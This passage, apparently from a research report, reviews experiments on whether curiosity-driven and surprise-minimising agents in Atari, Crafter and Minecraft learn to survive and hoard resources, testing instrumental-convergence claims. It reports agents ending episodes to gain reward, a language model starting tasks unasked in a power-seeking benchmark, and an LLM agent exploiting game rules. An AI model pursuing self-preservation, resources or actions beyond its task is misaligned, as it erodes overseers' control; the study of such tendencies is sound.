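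Burda and colleagues also ran agents in Montezuma's Revenge with no game reward. They compared an episodic version, where the novelty bonus stopped at "game over", with a non-episodic one, where it carried on into the next game. The non-episodic agents explored more rooms and scored higher. With γ = 0.999, one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Penalising death should have done little harm if avoiding death were always a good way to find novelty. The result fits Burda and colleagues' example of a player who risks a "game over" to reach a secret room. But they measured rooms and scores, not deaths, so we can't tell whether the agents that explored more also died more often.

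### Agents that minimise surprise

Self-generated objectives other than curiosity can also produce survival. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to avoid surprise rather than explore. Each agent keeps a running estimate p of how likely each state is, given what it has seen so far in the episode. Its reward for reaching state s is log p(s), which is high for familiar states and low for surprising ones.

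On a small Tetris board, the trained agent stopped losing and did as well as an agent rewarded for not losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because surprising things happen in them even if the agent does nothing. For comparison, they ran two novelty-seeking methods, random network distillation and a form of prediction-error curiosity. In Tetris, those agents created increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them. Their results got worse during training in both Tetris and Doom, and the novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

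An appendix to *SMiRL* explains that its surprise minimisers originally tended to die early, which makes it less striking that a surprise minimiser survives in Tetris and a curious agent survives in Breakout despite their nearly opposite objectives. In Doom, the surprise minimisers ended each episode as soon as they could, because a new episode returned them to a similar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to switch on "god mode", in which the player can't be killed. In Tetris, the agent could end the game early by quickly stacking pieces in one tower. To discourage this, the researchers made the board clear after a loss while the episode, and the agent's record of what it had seen, continued.

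The dodging in Doom is not evidence that the agent learned to survive, because it couldn't die. The Tetris agent learned to avoid losing, but only after its designers removed the benefit of losing early.

The boredom formula also explains why these agents had an incentive to end the game. For a surprise minimiser, b₀ and b₁ are rewards for familiarity. The opening is the most familiar part of the game, so b₀ is larger than b₁ and dying increases the agent's reward. The same restart gives a curious agent an incentive to stay alive, because familiar screens earn it less reward.

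### Atari exploration since 2018

Researchers still use Atari to test new exploration bonuses, but mostly to see which gives the best scores. In *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022) reward an agent when two networks produce different outputs for the same state. They report better Atari results than earlier curiosity methods, both with and without game reward.

More recent Atari work tends to use the game reward again. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward an agent for improving its predictions. This is meant to keep it from being drawn to random noise, a problem they still call open. In Atari, they add this bonus to the game reward and compare methods by how much game reward each collects. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, present Wayfarer, which has the best results on ten especially hard Atari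 games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Wayfarer learns reusable skills without game reward but uses that reward to decide when to apply them.

Research on agents without any task reward has largely moved to other environments. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compares 24 exploration objectives in simulated robots and a fast version of Crafter, and judges them by how well the resulting agents handle later tasks. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), which uses Game Boy games, treats it as established that curiosity can entirely replace game reward in simpler environments like Atari. That overstates the evidence, since curious agents beat random play in only about three quarters of the Atari games. The paper finds that agents driven by curiosity alone can't complete Game Boy games. These agents often learned a single route to one highly rewarded event, such as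 entering a new map, so the team trained several generations in sequence and rewarded each only for what earlier ones hadn't found.

The 2018 experiments therefore remain the main evidence on whether exploration agents in Atari avoid death when training doesn't penalise it directly.

### Two readings of the evidence

The table lists the results that bear most directly on survival.

| Objective | Environment | What happened at death in training | Behaviour |
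|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Breakout | Game restarted, no signal | Avoided running out of lives |
| Random network distillation with game reward | Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! | Game reward ended, novelty bonus continued | Kept returning to hazards |
| Novelty seeking, two methods | Tetris | Episode had a fixed length | Results got worse during training |
| Surprise minimisation | Tetris | Board cleared, episode continued | Stopped losing |
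| Surprise minimisation | Doom, original version | New episode began from a similar state | Ended the episode as soon as possible |
| Surprise minimisation | Doom, modified version | Agent could not die | Dodged fireballs |

One reading of the evidence is that survival is useful for many different objectives, as Bostrom's thesis says. Curiosity and surprise minimisation are a good test of this because they have so little in common, but they led to survival in different games. When Berseth and colleagues ran both in Tetris, only the surprise minimiser learned to survive, and it did so under rules they had changed for that purpose.

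The rival explanation is that Atari games are designed so that survival is rewarded whatever the agent's objective. Burda and colleagues explain their agents' high scores in a similar way, and this accounts well for the results in Breakout and Mario. But it doesn't hold for every objective, since an agent rewarded for seeing the opening screen would benefit from dying as often as possible.

The evidence fits a narrower claim better than either reading: an agent learns to avoid death when its objective assigns less value to what follows death than to what the agent could reach by staying alive. In most Atari games, a restart returns the agent to familiar material and new material lies further on, so a curious agent learns to survive. Anyone who knew the objective and how the game restarted could have predicted this without the power-seeking theorems. The survival of curious Atari agents is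 therefore almost no evidence that most objectives favour survival.

The Breakout result does support the other part of the practical hypothesis, that trained agents can discover that survival is useful. Nobody rewarded the agent for staying alive, and its training included no signal that a game had ended. It still learned to protect its lives because survival served its objective, although the wall of bricks made that connection fairly easy to find.

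One could test the boredom explanation directly by changing what happens after the agent dies. If losing in Breakout sent the player to an unfamiliar wall of bricks each time, a curious agent should start losing on purpose, while an agent with a more general tendency to survive should keep the ball in play.

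## Judging the evidence on items, tools and survival from Crafter and Minecraft

Crafter comes close to the test proposed for Breakout, because a player who dies in Crafter restarts in an unfamiliar world. It also has materials and tools, so researchers can see what an exploration agent picks up as well as whether it survives.

### The rules of Crafter

Each Crafter world is a randomly generated grid of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees a patch nine cells wide and seven high, with its health, food, water, rest and inventory shown below. At every step it chooses one of 17 actions, such as moving, sleeping, making a wooden pickaxe or interacting with whatever is in front of it.

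In Crafter, food, water and rest run down over time. The player restores them by eating cows or home-grown fruit, drinking from a lake, and sleeping somewhere safe from monsters. If any of the three reaches zero, the player starts losing health. Zombies and skeletons also take health, and lava kills the player. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps, and the next one begins in a different world with an empty inventory. Hafner wanted survival to take effort, because in many earlier environments an agent could stay alive by doing nothing.

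Tools depend on materials and on other tools. Trees give wood, which the player needs to place a table. Next to the table, the player can turn more wood into a pickaxe or a sword. A wooden pickaxe lets the player mine stone, which makes better tools and a furnace. Iron tools require wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby, and only an iron pickaxe can mine diamond. Because wood is useful for almost everything that comes later, an unrewarded agent that collects it looks like a case of instrumental convergence.

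The 22 achievements cover collecting, crafting, building, eating, fighting, and waking up after a sleep. Each counts once per episode. Hafner's overall score is

score = exp[(1/22) × Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

where sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i, in per cent. An agent that unlocked every achievement in 2 per cent of its episodes would score 2 per cent. So can an agent that drinks in half its episodes and never finds iron.

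Crafter's own reward gives the player 1 the first time they unlock each achievement in an episode, adds 0.1 for each health point regained and subtracts 0.1 for each one lost.

### What Hafner's explorers collected

Hafner trained two exploration agents, one with random network distillation (RND) and the other with Plan2Explore. Each trained for 1 million steps, and Hafner repeated the training with 10 random seeds. Plan2Explore scored 2.1 per cent and RND 2.0, against 1.6 for random actions. DreamerV2, which learned from the game's reward, scored 10.0. Human experts, who had read the instructions and practised for several hours, scored 50.5.

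These scores date from 2021 and no longer show what agents can do in Crafter. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, trained agents with the game's reward for 10 billion steps in a fast reimplementation of Crafter, and recorded episodes from them that score 97.8 per cent. The older results still matter here because Hafner published his unrewarded agents' success rate on every achievement. The table gives the most relevant rates, in per cent of training episodes.

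| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2, with game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 80.0 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 |
| Place a table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.7 |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 86.6 |
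| Plant a sapling | 44.6 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 84.4 |
| Eat a cow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 17.1 |
| Defeat a zombie | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 53.1 |
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 92.8 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Collect diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The explorers collected wood in about twice as many episodes as the random agent and drank in about five times as many. Those gaps are too large to be due to chance. But "gathering water" overstates the second result, because a player can't carry water and the agent only had to drink from a lake at least once.

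Some of the increase in wood probably comes from travel, since an agent that seeks new scenery will pass more trees than one that moves randomly near its starting point. But travel doesn't explain everything. A player starts with nothing, so it must collect wood before it can place a table. RND placed a table in about a third of the episodes in which it had collected wood, and the random agent did so in fewer than a fifth. The explorers either collected more wood each time or tried more things with it.

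The sapling results are harder to reconcile with a tendency to acquire resources. A planted sapling grows into food, which makes it the closest thing in Crafter to an investment, yet both explorers collected and planted saplings less often than the random agent did. Plan2Explore, at least, seems capable of planting them more often. Hafner built it on DreamerV2 with the same settings, and DreamerV2 planted a sapling in 84 per cent of its episodes when the game rewarded it for doing so. A more likely reason is that saplings come from ordinary grass, which a curious agent soon learns to predict and then stops seeking out.

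### Whether the explorers stayed alive

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* states in a figure caption that Plan2Explore finds food and defeats monsters more often to ensure longer survival. The success rates give this little support. Plan2Explore ate a cow in 0.7 per cent of its episodes and defeated a zombie in 0.2 per cent, and RND's rates were slightly higher for both.

Hafner reports no episode lengths for these agents, but the rates limit how well they could have survived. The only foods are cows and home-grown fruit, and neither explorer ever ate fruit. In about 99 per cent of their episodes, they ate nothing. A player that never eats can't last the full 10,000 steps, so nearly all those episodes must have ended in death, either from hunger or from something else before hunger could kill them.

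The explorers could still have outlived the random agent. The rates for water and wood would fit that, since a longer life gives more chances to find a lake or a tree. But the rates for waking up suggest the opposite. To unlock that achievement, a player has to live long enough to get tired, then sleep and wake. The random agent did this in 94 per cent of its episodes and RND in only 8 per cent. RND may have died before it slept or avoided sleep because nothing new happens during it, and the success rates fit either explanation.

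Hafner also gives the game reward that each agent would have earned per episode near the end of training. The figures are 2.1 for random actions, 0.7 for RND and 2.1 for Plan2Explore. This total includes health, but it doesn't measure survival, because gains and losses of health cancel out. A player that starts with all 9 health points and dies loses a total of 0.9 reward from health, whether it lived for 100 steps or 9,000.

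Health can therefore explain at most 0.9 of the gap of 1.4 between RND and random actions, so at least 0.5 must come from achievements. On these averages, RND was unlocking fewer different achievements per life by the end of its training than an agent acting at random. The size of the difference is uncertain, since Hafner gives both figures as plus or minus 1.3, but the direction would make sense because RND's novelty reward shrinks as tasks become familiar.

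How much reason a curious agent has to survive in Crafter probably depends on what it is carrying. Hafner trained both explorers to count rewards that came after death, as Burda and colleagues had done in Atari. In Breakout, dying returns the agent to a familiar opening, but in Crafter it brings a new map, which may itself be novel. The agent also loses its inventory, and with it the chance to see things that need tools. This could be a serious loss for an agent that has just reached coal, but an agent in grassland with no items loses very little. This is an inference from the rules, and Hafner did not test it.

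One could test it by giving some agents the same world after every death and others a new one. In *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Ferrao and Cunha (2025) trained novelty-seeking agents for 1 million steps in a single fixed Crafter world. But they wanted to know whether this training helped the agents earn game reward later, and they report only that reward, so their experiment doesn't answer the question.

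### Adults, children and agents in the same game

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, had people and agents play Crafter without giving them a goal. They analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who watched a short video about the controls and then had up to 20 minutes to play, with no score on the screen. To make the game manageable, the researchers lengthened the daylight and removed five of the most advanced actions.

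They compared these players with four kinds of agent:

- NovelD, which gets a large reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory;
- APT, which gets a reward for state entropy;
- an agent trained on the game's own reward;
- a random baseline that did nothing 47.5 per cent of the time, to match the pace of the human players.

Thirteen agents trained in each setting for 1 million steps. Adults did better than NovelD and APT on every score, including achievements and the share of the map visited. The reward-trained agent also beat NovelD and APT on most scores, and it matched the adults on achievements per episode. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar results.

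Lidayan and colleagues then computed entropy, information gain and empowerment from the records of play. They described a state by what the player was facing, what it was carrying, and whether its food, water, rest or health had just gone up. They left out movement. Entropy measured how evenly players spread their time over these states. Information gain measured how much each action added to what the player had already tried, with repeats counting for less. Empowerment measured how far the choice of action determined the next state, added up over all the states the player had visited.

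NovelD matched the reward-trained agent on entropy and empowerment, and beat it on information gain. This seems like good evidence for instrumental convergence, because an agent that sought only novelty ended up with as much control as one rewarded for progress in the game.

The empowerment measure makes the result less impressive. A player's total includes every state it has ever been in, even after it dies and loses everything it was carrying. Picking up an item also changes the inventory, which counts as a new state. A high total therefore shows that NovelD had tried many situations in which its actions mattered, but not that it held on to anything that gave it control.

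The oddest result is that APT did worse than the other trained agents on all three quantities, even entropy, which it maximises. This may be because the two kinds of entropy differ. APT measures entropy in an abstract representation of everything the agent observes, so it can probably earn reward by walking through varied scenery without touching anything. Lidayan and colleagues computed an entropy that ignores walking. As at the pickaxe fork, the answer depends on what counts as a separate state, so nobody can predict whether an agent will gather wood just from knowing that it maximises "state entropy".

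Among the human players, those with more entropy and empowerment also unlocked more achievements, while information gain was not linked to achievements. Lidayan and colleagues conclude that entropy and empowerment may be better guides for designing exploration rewards. They also found that entropy rose quickly and levelled off while empowerment kept rising, and they suggest that agents should look for variety early and control later. But the correlation with achievements arises partly because most achievements add something to the inventory or raise one of the player's levels, and either change creates a new state in these measures. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they described the states.

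The human players are a useful baseline for judging survival. They each played between 5 and 28 episodes. Twenty minutes of play is roughly 6,000 steps, less than the 10,000-step episode limit, so every episode they finished must have ended in death. People understand death, but they still died repeatedly in a game that restarts. One participant said aloud, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". Frequent deaths in Crafter are therefore weak evidence that an agent would be careless where death was final.

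The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those whose remarks were more often about goals unlocked more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. Ten children is a very small sample, but stated goals had already helped agents explore.

### Goals suggested by a language model

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, trained Crafter agents on goals from the language model Codex. At each step, a program describes in words what the agent sees and carries. Codex reads the description and suggests goals, such as "chop tree". A second program describes what the agent actually did, and the agent receives a reward if that description is close enough in meaning to one of the suggestions.

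These agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. Agents trained with RND or APT unlocked fewer than 3, and an agent rewarded for a complete list of sensible goals unlocked 9. Du and colleagues had modified the game so that fights were easier and the table required fewer materials. They also replaced the all-purpose "do" action with combinations of verbs and nouns, many of them nonsensical, for a total of 260 actions.

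The agents received no reward from the game, but the reward they did receive came close to a list of useful things to do. Du and colleagues prompted Codex for the best actions the player could take and gave it two worked examples. Those examples contained 6 of the 10 sensible actions that later earned the agents reward. The agents were also rewarded for variety, because each goal earned reward only once per episode. When Du and colleagues dropped that rule, the agents repeated a small set of easy goals.

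The same rule discouraged agents from building up a stock. One of the later tasks was to chop four trees in a row, which Du and colleagues chose partly because they expected the rule to have kept agents from doing it regularly. An agent under this rule learns to take one piece of wood and move on. If it doesn't hoard, we can't infer from that whether hoarding would be useful for other objectives.

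Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues use this as their example of how a missing suggestion can permanently stop an agent from learning a key skill. Agents need the pickaxe to progress to stone, coal, iron and diamond, so if they generally sought whatever widened their options, they should have sought this item most. However, the program sometimes rewarded them for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe, which reduced their need for one, and they might never have found out what it was for. Even so, the case suggests that what these agents collected depended more on the list of suggestions than on how useful the items were.

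Later work with language agents also tests for variety. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) judges its Crafter agent partly by how many of the 22 achievements it has learned as skills. This is a sensible measure of competence, but a high count shows that the agent learned a wide range of skills, which is what the researchers were looking for.

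### Newer exploration bonuses

Much of the recent work uses Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter with the same 22 achievements. *Craftax* (2024), the paper that introduced it, tests RND and two other exploration bonuses only as additions to ordinary reward-based training, so its results don't isolate the effect of exploration.

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) give their agents no task reward in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*. Their method, C-TeC, trains one network to represent the current state and action and another to represent later states. Training pulls the two representations together when the later state followed that state and action. The agent's reward is the distance that remains between them, so it is high where the future is hard to predict from the present. Unlike the RND bonus, this reward does not fade to zero as the agent covers the environment.

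Agents trained for 1 billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a thousand times as many as Hafner used. C-TeC's success rates, summed across achievements, were higher than those of RND, two other exploration bonuses and random actions. In the original Crafter, C-TeC also beat ETD, a method that rewards an agent for reaching places that take a long time to get to from where it has already been.

Mohamed and colleagues suspect that C-TeC outperforms ETD because it favours states that can lead to more possible futures. In a small example with branching paths, the C-TeC agent preferred to wait at a fork from which it could still reach several places, while the ETD agent went to the end of a path. If that explanation is right, C-TeC resembles empowerment and is poor evidence for the same reason that empowerment is.

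The settings used in Craftax-Classic make this explanation less convincing there. C-TeC weights later states by its own discount rate, set to 0.3 for this game, so about 91 per cent of the weight falls on the present state and the next one. The bonus therefore depends little on states further ahead, although the agent still plans for future bonuses at the usual discount rate of 0.99. The reported totals also count only how many kinds of things the agents did, not how long they lived or how much they carried.

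### Agents with nothing left to live for

Some of the most informative evidence about survival in Crafter comes from agents that did receive the game's reward. Park and colleagues wanted recordings of skilled play and started from the standard reward, which gives points for each achievement once per episode. These agents ended their episodes early once they could unlock nothing more. When Park and colleagues subtracted 10 points for dying, the agents lived longer and scored higher, partly because some achievements, such as eating a ripe plant, require a long wait. In the final recordings, 69 per cent of episodes ran to the 10,000-step limit.

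Survival was useful to these agents while they still had achievements to unlock. After that, the only reward left came from small changes in health, which wasn't enough to keep the agents alive. This fits the pattern in Atari, where agents protected their lives when staying alive led to something that scored well under their objective.

Park and colleagues also wanted recordings of agents filling their inventories, so they gave one set of agents a reward of 0.1 for every item gained and a penalty of 0.1 for every item put down. The penalty kept agents from increasing their total reward by placing a stone and mining it again. This suggests that the researchers didn't expect agents to build up large stocks without a reward for doing so, though it doesn't prove that none would have.

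The best-known examples of self-preservation in Crafter also come from rewarded agents. Hafner describes agents that dug shelters against zombies, blocked arrows with stones and tended plantations for a steady supply of food. These DreamerV2 agents were trained for 50 million steps on a reward that included health. Park and colleagues' agents that built shelters on water also had the penalty for dying.

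Rewarding a Crafter agent for health alone doesn't seem to lead it to make tools. *From Laws to Motivation* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of only 0.9 per cent for such an agent, below Hafner's random baseline. The paper's explanation is that the agent concentrates on survival and avoids deeper exploration because exploring lowers its health at first. But the results table lists zero training steps for this agent, so the score may describe an agent that had learned nothing. If the result held up, it would be hard to reconcile with the prediction that agents acquire resources, because tools and shelter ought to help an agent rewarded only for health.

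### Minecraft and curious language models

Minecraft would be a richer environment to study, but experiments there are slow. According to Park and colleagues, a skilled player typically needs 23,975 steps to get a diamond in Minecraft and 712 in Crafter. An agent that explores without reward has to find much of that sequence by chance.

The best-known Minecraft agents had other guidance. DreamerV3, which Ferrao and Cunha describe as the first algorithm to obtain a diamond in Minecraft from scratch, learned from a sparse game reward. VPT learned from videos of people playing. Voyager, which Wang and colleagues built around the language model GPT-4 in 2023, had no game reward, but it had instructions to discover as many diverse things as possible, so its large collection of different items mainly shows that it could follow them.

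In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a small simulated island and ran 13 copies for 30 hours each. The model read a description of itself as curious and easily bored, but it received no task and was not trained on an exploration objective. The island held twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the objects went back to their starting places, but the agent kept its written notes.

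One of the agents discovered that new blocks appear when the rock hits the ground hard enough. It called the rock a "block-manufacturing tool" and noted that its supply was now unlimited. In the next hour it used 31 cubes to spell its name. Later it went bowling with the rock and laid out stars and constellations. Nothing on the island runs down or attacks, so a large stock of blocks was useful only for whatever the agent chose to build.

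The agents did accumulate knowledge, as their notes grew steadily and they rarely deleted anything. On four later tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower, experienced agents generally did better than new ones. When Cloos and colleagues removed the notes about a particular technique, performance fell on the task that needed it. This pattern resembles the version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, which rises as they learn. But the researchers had given each agent a file for recording useful techniques, so keeping notes was part of the design.

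The agent that found the new blocks was also trying to stand inside the ring, but the game's rules prevented it from placing the ring around itself. So it put the ring where players reappear, then walked off the edge of the island to reappear inside the ring.

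## Measuring resource acquisition apart from task competence

Task competence is how reliably an agent can bring about a result when someone trains it or asks it to. Resource acquisition is gathering resources beyond what the agent's present objective calls for. A skilled agent may walk past every tree because its objective gives it no reason to gather wood, while a clumsy one may pick up whatever it touches and never use it. The practical hypothesis is about acquisition, but most published Crafter results measure something closer to competence.

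### Why achievement scores can't separate the two

Crafter's success rates count only first unlocks, and they also rise with skill even when the objective stays the same. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) reports these rates for an agent trained on Crafter's own reward. Between about 100,000 and 10 billion steps, the agent's success rate rose from 44 to 100 per cent for collecting wood and from 0 to 97 per cent for making an iron pickaxe. The reward never changed, so the increase reflects what the agent had learned to do.

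The overall score also mixes gathering with sleeping, eating and fighting, so the result depends on which achievements one includes. The table applies Hafner's formula to his published success rates for different sets of achievements.

| Achievements included | Random | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| All except waking up | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Only the 12 that put an item in the inventory | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
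| Those 12 without saplings | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

(Hafner scored each training run separately and then averaged, which is why his own figure for random actions is 1.6.)

Leaving waking up out of the score, since it has nothing to do with resources, puts RND ahead of Plan2Explore and widens RND's lead over random actions from about 30 to about 60 per cent. If only items other than saplings are counted, both explorers score more than twice as high as the random agent. Using this last row to show that explorers gather resources would be hard to defend, because saplings are a source of food.

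### General measures computed from recorded play

One alternative is to record everything an agent does and compute general quantities from the log. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, did this for three Atari games and a Minecraft task that rewards the player for collecting wood. In each Atari game they ran seven agents: one that did nothing, one that acted at random, one trained on the game's reward with the standard algorithm PPO, and four curious agents that used either RND or prediction error, each with and without game reward. They left out the two prediction-error agents in Minecraft because it is slower to run.

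They shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels and treated each distinct result as a state. They then used the counts of states, actions and next states to compute entropy, information gain and empowerment over each agent's whole lifetime. The table shows how each quantity correlates with game reward.

| Game | Entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
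| Seaquest | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| All four combined | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The correlations in each single-game row come from seven agents, or five in Minecraft, and Matusch and colleagues warn that they are not statistically significant, though the combined correlations are. All three quantities correlated more strongly with how closely an agent's states overlapped with those of human players (0.89, 0.79 and 0.66) than with task reward.

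In the Minecraft row, the correlation of 0.98 between entropy and reward comes almost entirely from the agent that did nothing, so it is weak evidence that entropy can be used to detect wood-gathering. That agent had no reward and very low entropy, while the other four all collected wood at nearly the same rate. Without the inactive agent, the correlation on the published, rounded figures is about −0.2. The random agent had the highest entropy, which Matusch and colleagues attribute to the many different views it got by moving the camera.

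Empowerment is no better at measuring resource acquisition. Matusch and colleagues measured it as how much the actions an agent actually took determined what it saw one step later, so a player who stands still with a full inventory scores zero despite having many options. In Minecraft, the RND agent without game reward had almost four times the empowerment of the random agent, yet it collected wood at about the same rate (0.0013 versus 0.0012 reward per step). In Breakout, the random agent had the highest empowerment because almost every action moves the paddle.

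Small changes in a definition can also reverse the result. Matusch and colleagues found that information gain had a correlation of −0.44 with game reward when they counted every repeated transition, but 0.49 when they counted only unique transitions. These measures are useful for comparing styles of exploration, but measuring resource acquisition requires looking at the resources themselves.

### Log what the agent keeps

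Crafter makes this fairly easy. Agents see only the image, but the game gives researchers numeric inventory counts at every step. From these one can calculate how much the agent holds beyond what it is about to use:

excess at step t = units held at t − units the agent uses between t and t + H

Here H is a planning window, for example 100 steps. Units count as used if they go into tools or help the agent survive, such as stones placed to keep zombies out. Suppose two agents each gather six pieces of wood, so both get the same credit for "collect wood". The first crafts with all six within 100 steps and has an excess of zero. The second carries them for the rest of its life and has an excess of six for most of that time.

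However, an agent that hasn't learned to use wood will also carry it around. The random agent in Hafner's experiment seldom placed a table even when it had found wood, so it would probably show plenty of excess. One should therefore subtract the random agent's average excess from the tested agent's, and interpret the remainder as acquisition only if the tested agent has shown that it can use the item.

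If H is too short, saving up for a tool that needs many materials will look like hoarding. In that case, the excess will shrink as H grows. An inventory log also misses resources the agent has placed in the world, such as a field of saplings, so a farming agent may look poorer as its farm expands. Researchers can count planted saplings and placed stones using Crafter's labelled map of the world.

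*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a benchmark for language models, uses a similar subtraction. It had seven models carry out administration tasks on a Linux machine. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks", and counts only the excess over each task's minimum. The models' rates ranged from 0 to about 5.6 per cent after correction for errors by the AI judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it started on later tasks without being asked. Azarm and colleagues attribute these early starts largely to hallucination, so here too a failure of competence can look like acquisition.

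This definition doesn't transfer directly to an exploration agent, which has no assigned task to set the minimum. The minimum has to be worked out from what the agent's own objective requires. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) draws a related distinction for language models, testing separately whether a model prefers power when it has no obvious task and whether it pursues power as a means of completing one.

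### Scale behaviour by ability

If an agent gathers little, it may be unable to gather more. One way to allow for this is to compare it with an agent that someone trained to do well at the game:

index = (observed − random) / (reward-trained − random)

An index of 0 means that the agent gathers as much as a random agent, 1 means as much as the reward-trained agent, and a negative value means less than a random agent. The index is this report's suggestion, not an established measure of acquisition. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of similar form for how fully a model applies its abilities to a goal.

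The table applies it to Hafner's success rates. DreamerV2 and PPO both trained on the game's reward for 1 million steps, the same number of steps as the explorers.

| Achievement | RND compared with DreamerV2 | RND compared with PPO | Plan2Explore compared with DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 0.61 | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Collect wood | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Place a table | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
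| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Collect a sapling | −0.44 | −0.98 | −0.68 |

On wood, RND scores a little over a third of the way from random actions to DreamerV2. On the wooden pickaxe, it scores only about a twenty-fifth of the way, although the pickaxe gives access to stone and everything that comes after it. Both explorers score well below zero on saplings. One would not expect this pattern from agents that gather whatever is most useful, but the index has several faults, so it is unwise to rely on these numbers alone.

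The index depends heavily on the reference agent. RND normally learns with PPO, so PPO is arguably the fairer comparison, but PPO drank in only 30 per cent of its episodes and RND in 52 per cent, which gives an index of 2.04. Everitt and colleagues say that a value above 1 means someone has misjudged the agent's capabilities, which clearly happened here. PPO was trained to unlock 22 achievements, not just to drink, so an agent trained with a reward for the item in question would be a better reference.

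Everitt and colleagues instead test each part of a task separately and use simulation to estimate how well a model would do if it applied all the skills it had shown. For a gathering task, one could test whether an agent can find a tree, face it and harvest it.

The index is also meaningless when the reward-trained agent is no better than a random one. DreamerV2 woke up in 92.8 per cent of its episodes and the random agent in 93.6, which gives RND an index of 107 for waking up. In Matusch and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, the rounded figures for the agent trained to collect wood and the random agent are the same, so the index is undefined. Before using the index, one should check that its denominator is large compared with the variation between training runs.

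Unequal episode lengths are a subtler problem. Success rates are measured per episode, and an agent that lives longer has more time to find a tree. If the chance of picking up wood were the same at every step, living 2.4 times as long would raise the random agent's rate from 24.4 per cent to RND's 49.6 per cent. So the whole index of 0.37 for wood could reflect a longer life and no extra interest in wood. For water, the random agent would have to live 7.5 times as long, which seems less plausible. Without episode lengths, we can't tell from Hafner's results whether longer survival explains the index. A new experiment could compare agents over equal stretches of time to see whether the index shrinks.

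One can fix the remaining weakness, that success rates ignore quantity, by putting the average excess from the inventory log into the formula instead.

### Add control items

A curious agent may pick up an item because it looks new, because using it leads to new sights, or because the agent tends to gather useful things. For a game's existing items, several of these reasons usually apply at once. An experimenter can separate them by adding items that look new but unlock nothing and items that look dull but unlock a lot.

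| Item | Agent drawn to new sights | Agent that gathers what is useful |
|---|---|---|
| A strange gem that does nothing | Takes it until it becomes familiar | Stops taking it after learning that it does nothing |
| A dull pebble that unlocks many rooms | Takes it while the rooms are still new | Goes on taking and keeping it |

The second row shows why timing matters. While the rooms are new, even a purely curious agent has an instrumental reason to take the pebble. Taking it then is worth recording because it would show that the agent had discovered a useful means to its objective. But the agent must have explored the rooms thoroughly before taking the pebble can distinguish curiosity from a more general tendency to keep options open.

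Psychologists have used similar contrasts with people. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) reports experiments that distinguish empowerment from variety alone and from control alone. A wheel of fortune has many outcomes, but the player can't choose among them. A user can control a light switch, but it has only two settings. A dimmer dial is more empowering than either because it lets the user choose among many brightness levels.

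Designing such items requires a measure of how many further discoveries each one makes possible. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025), which studies how people combine items to invent new ones, counts the successful recipes that include an item and subtracts those the player has already found. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports that in Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining elements, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Both are striking discoveries, so a player who cares only about novelty has little reason to prefer "human".

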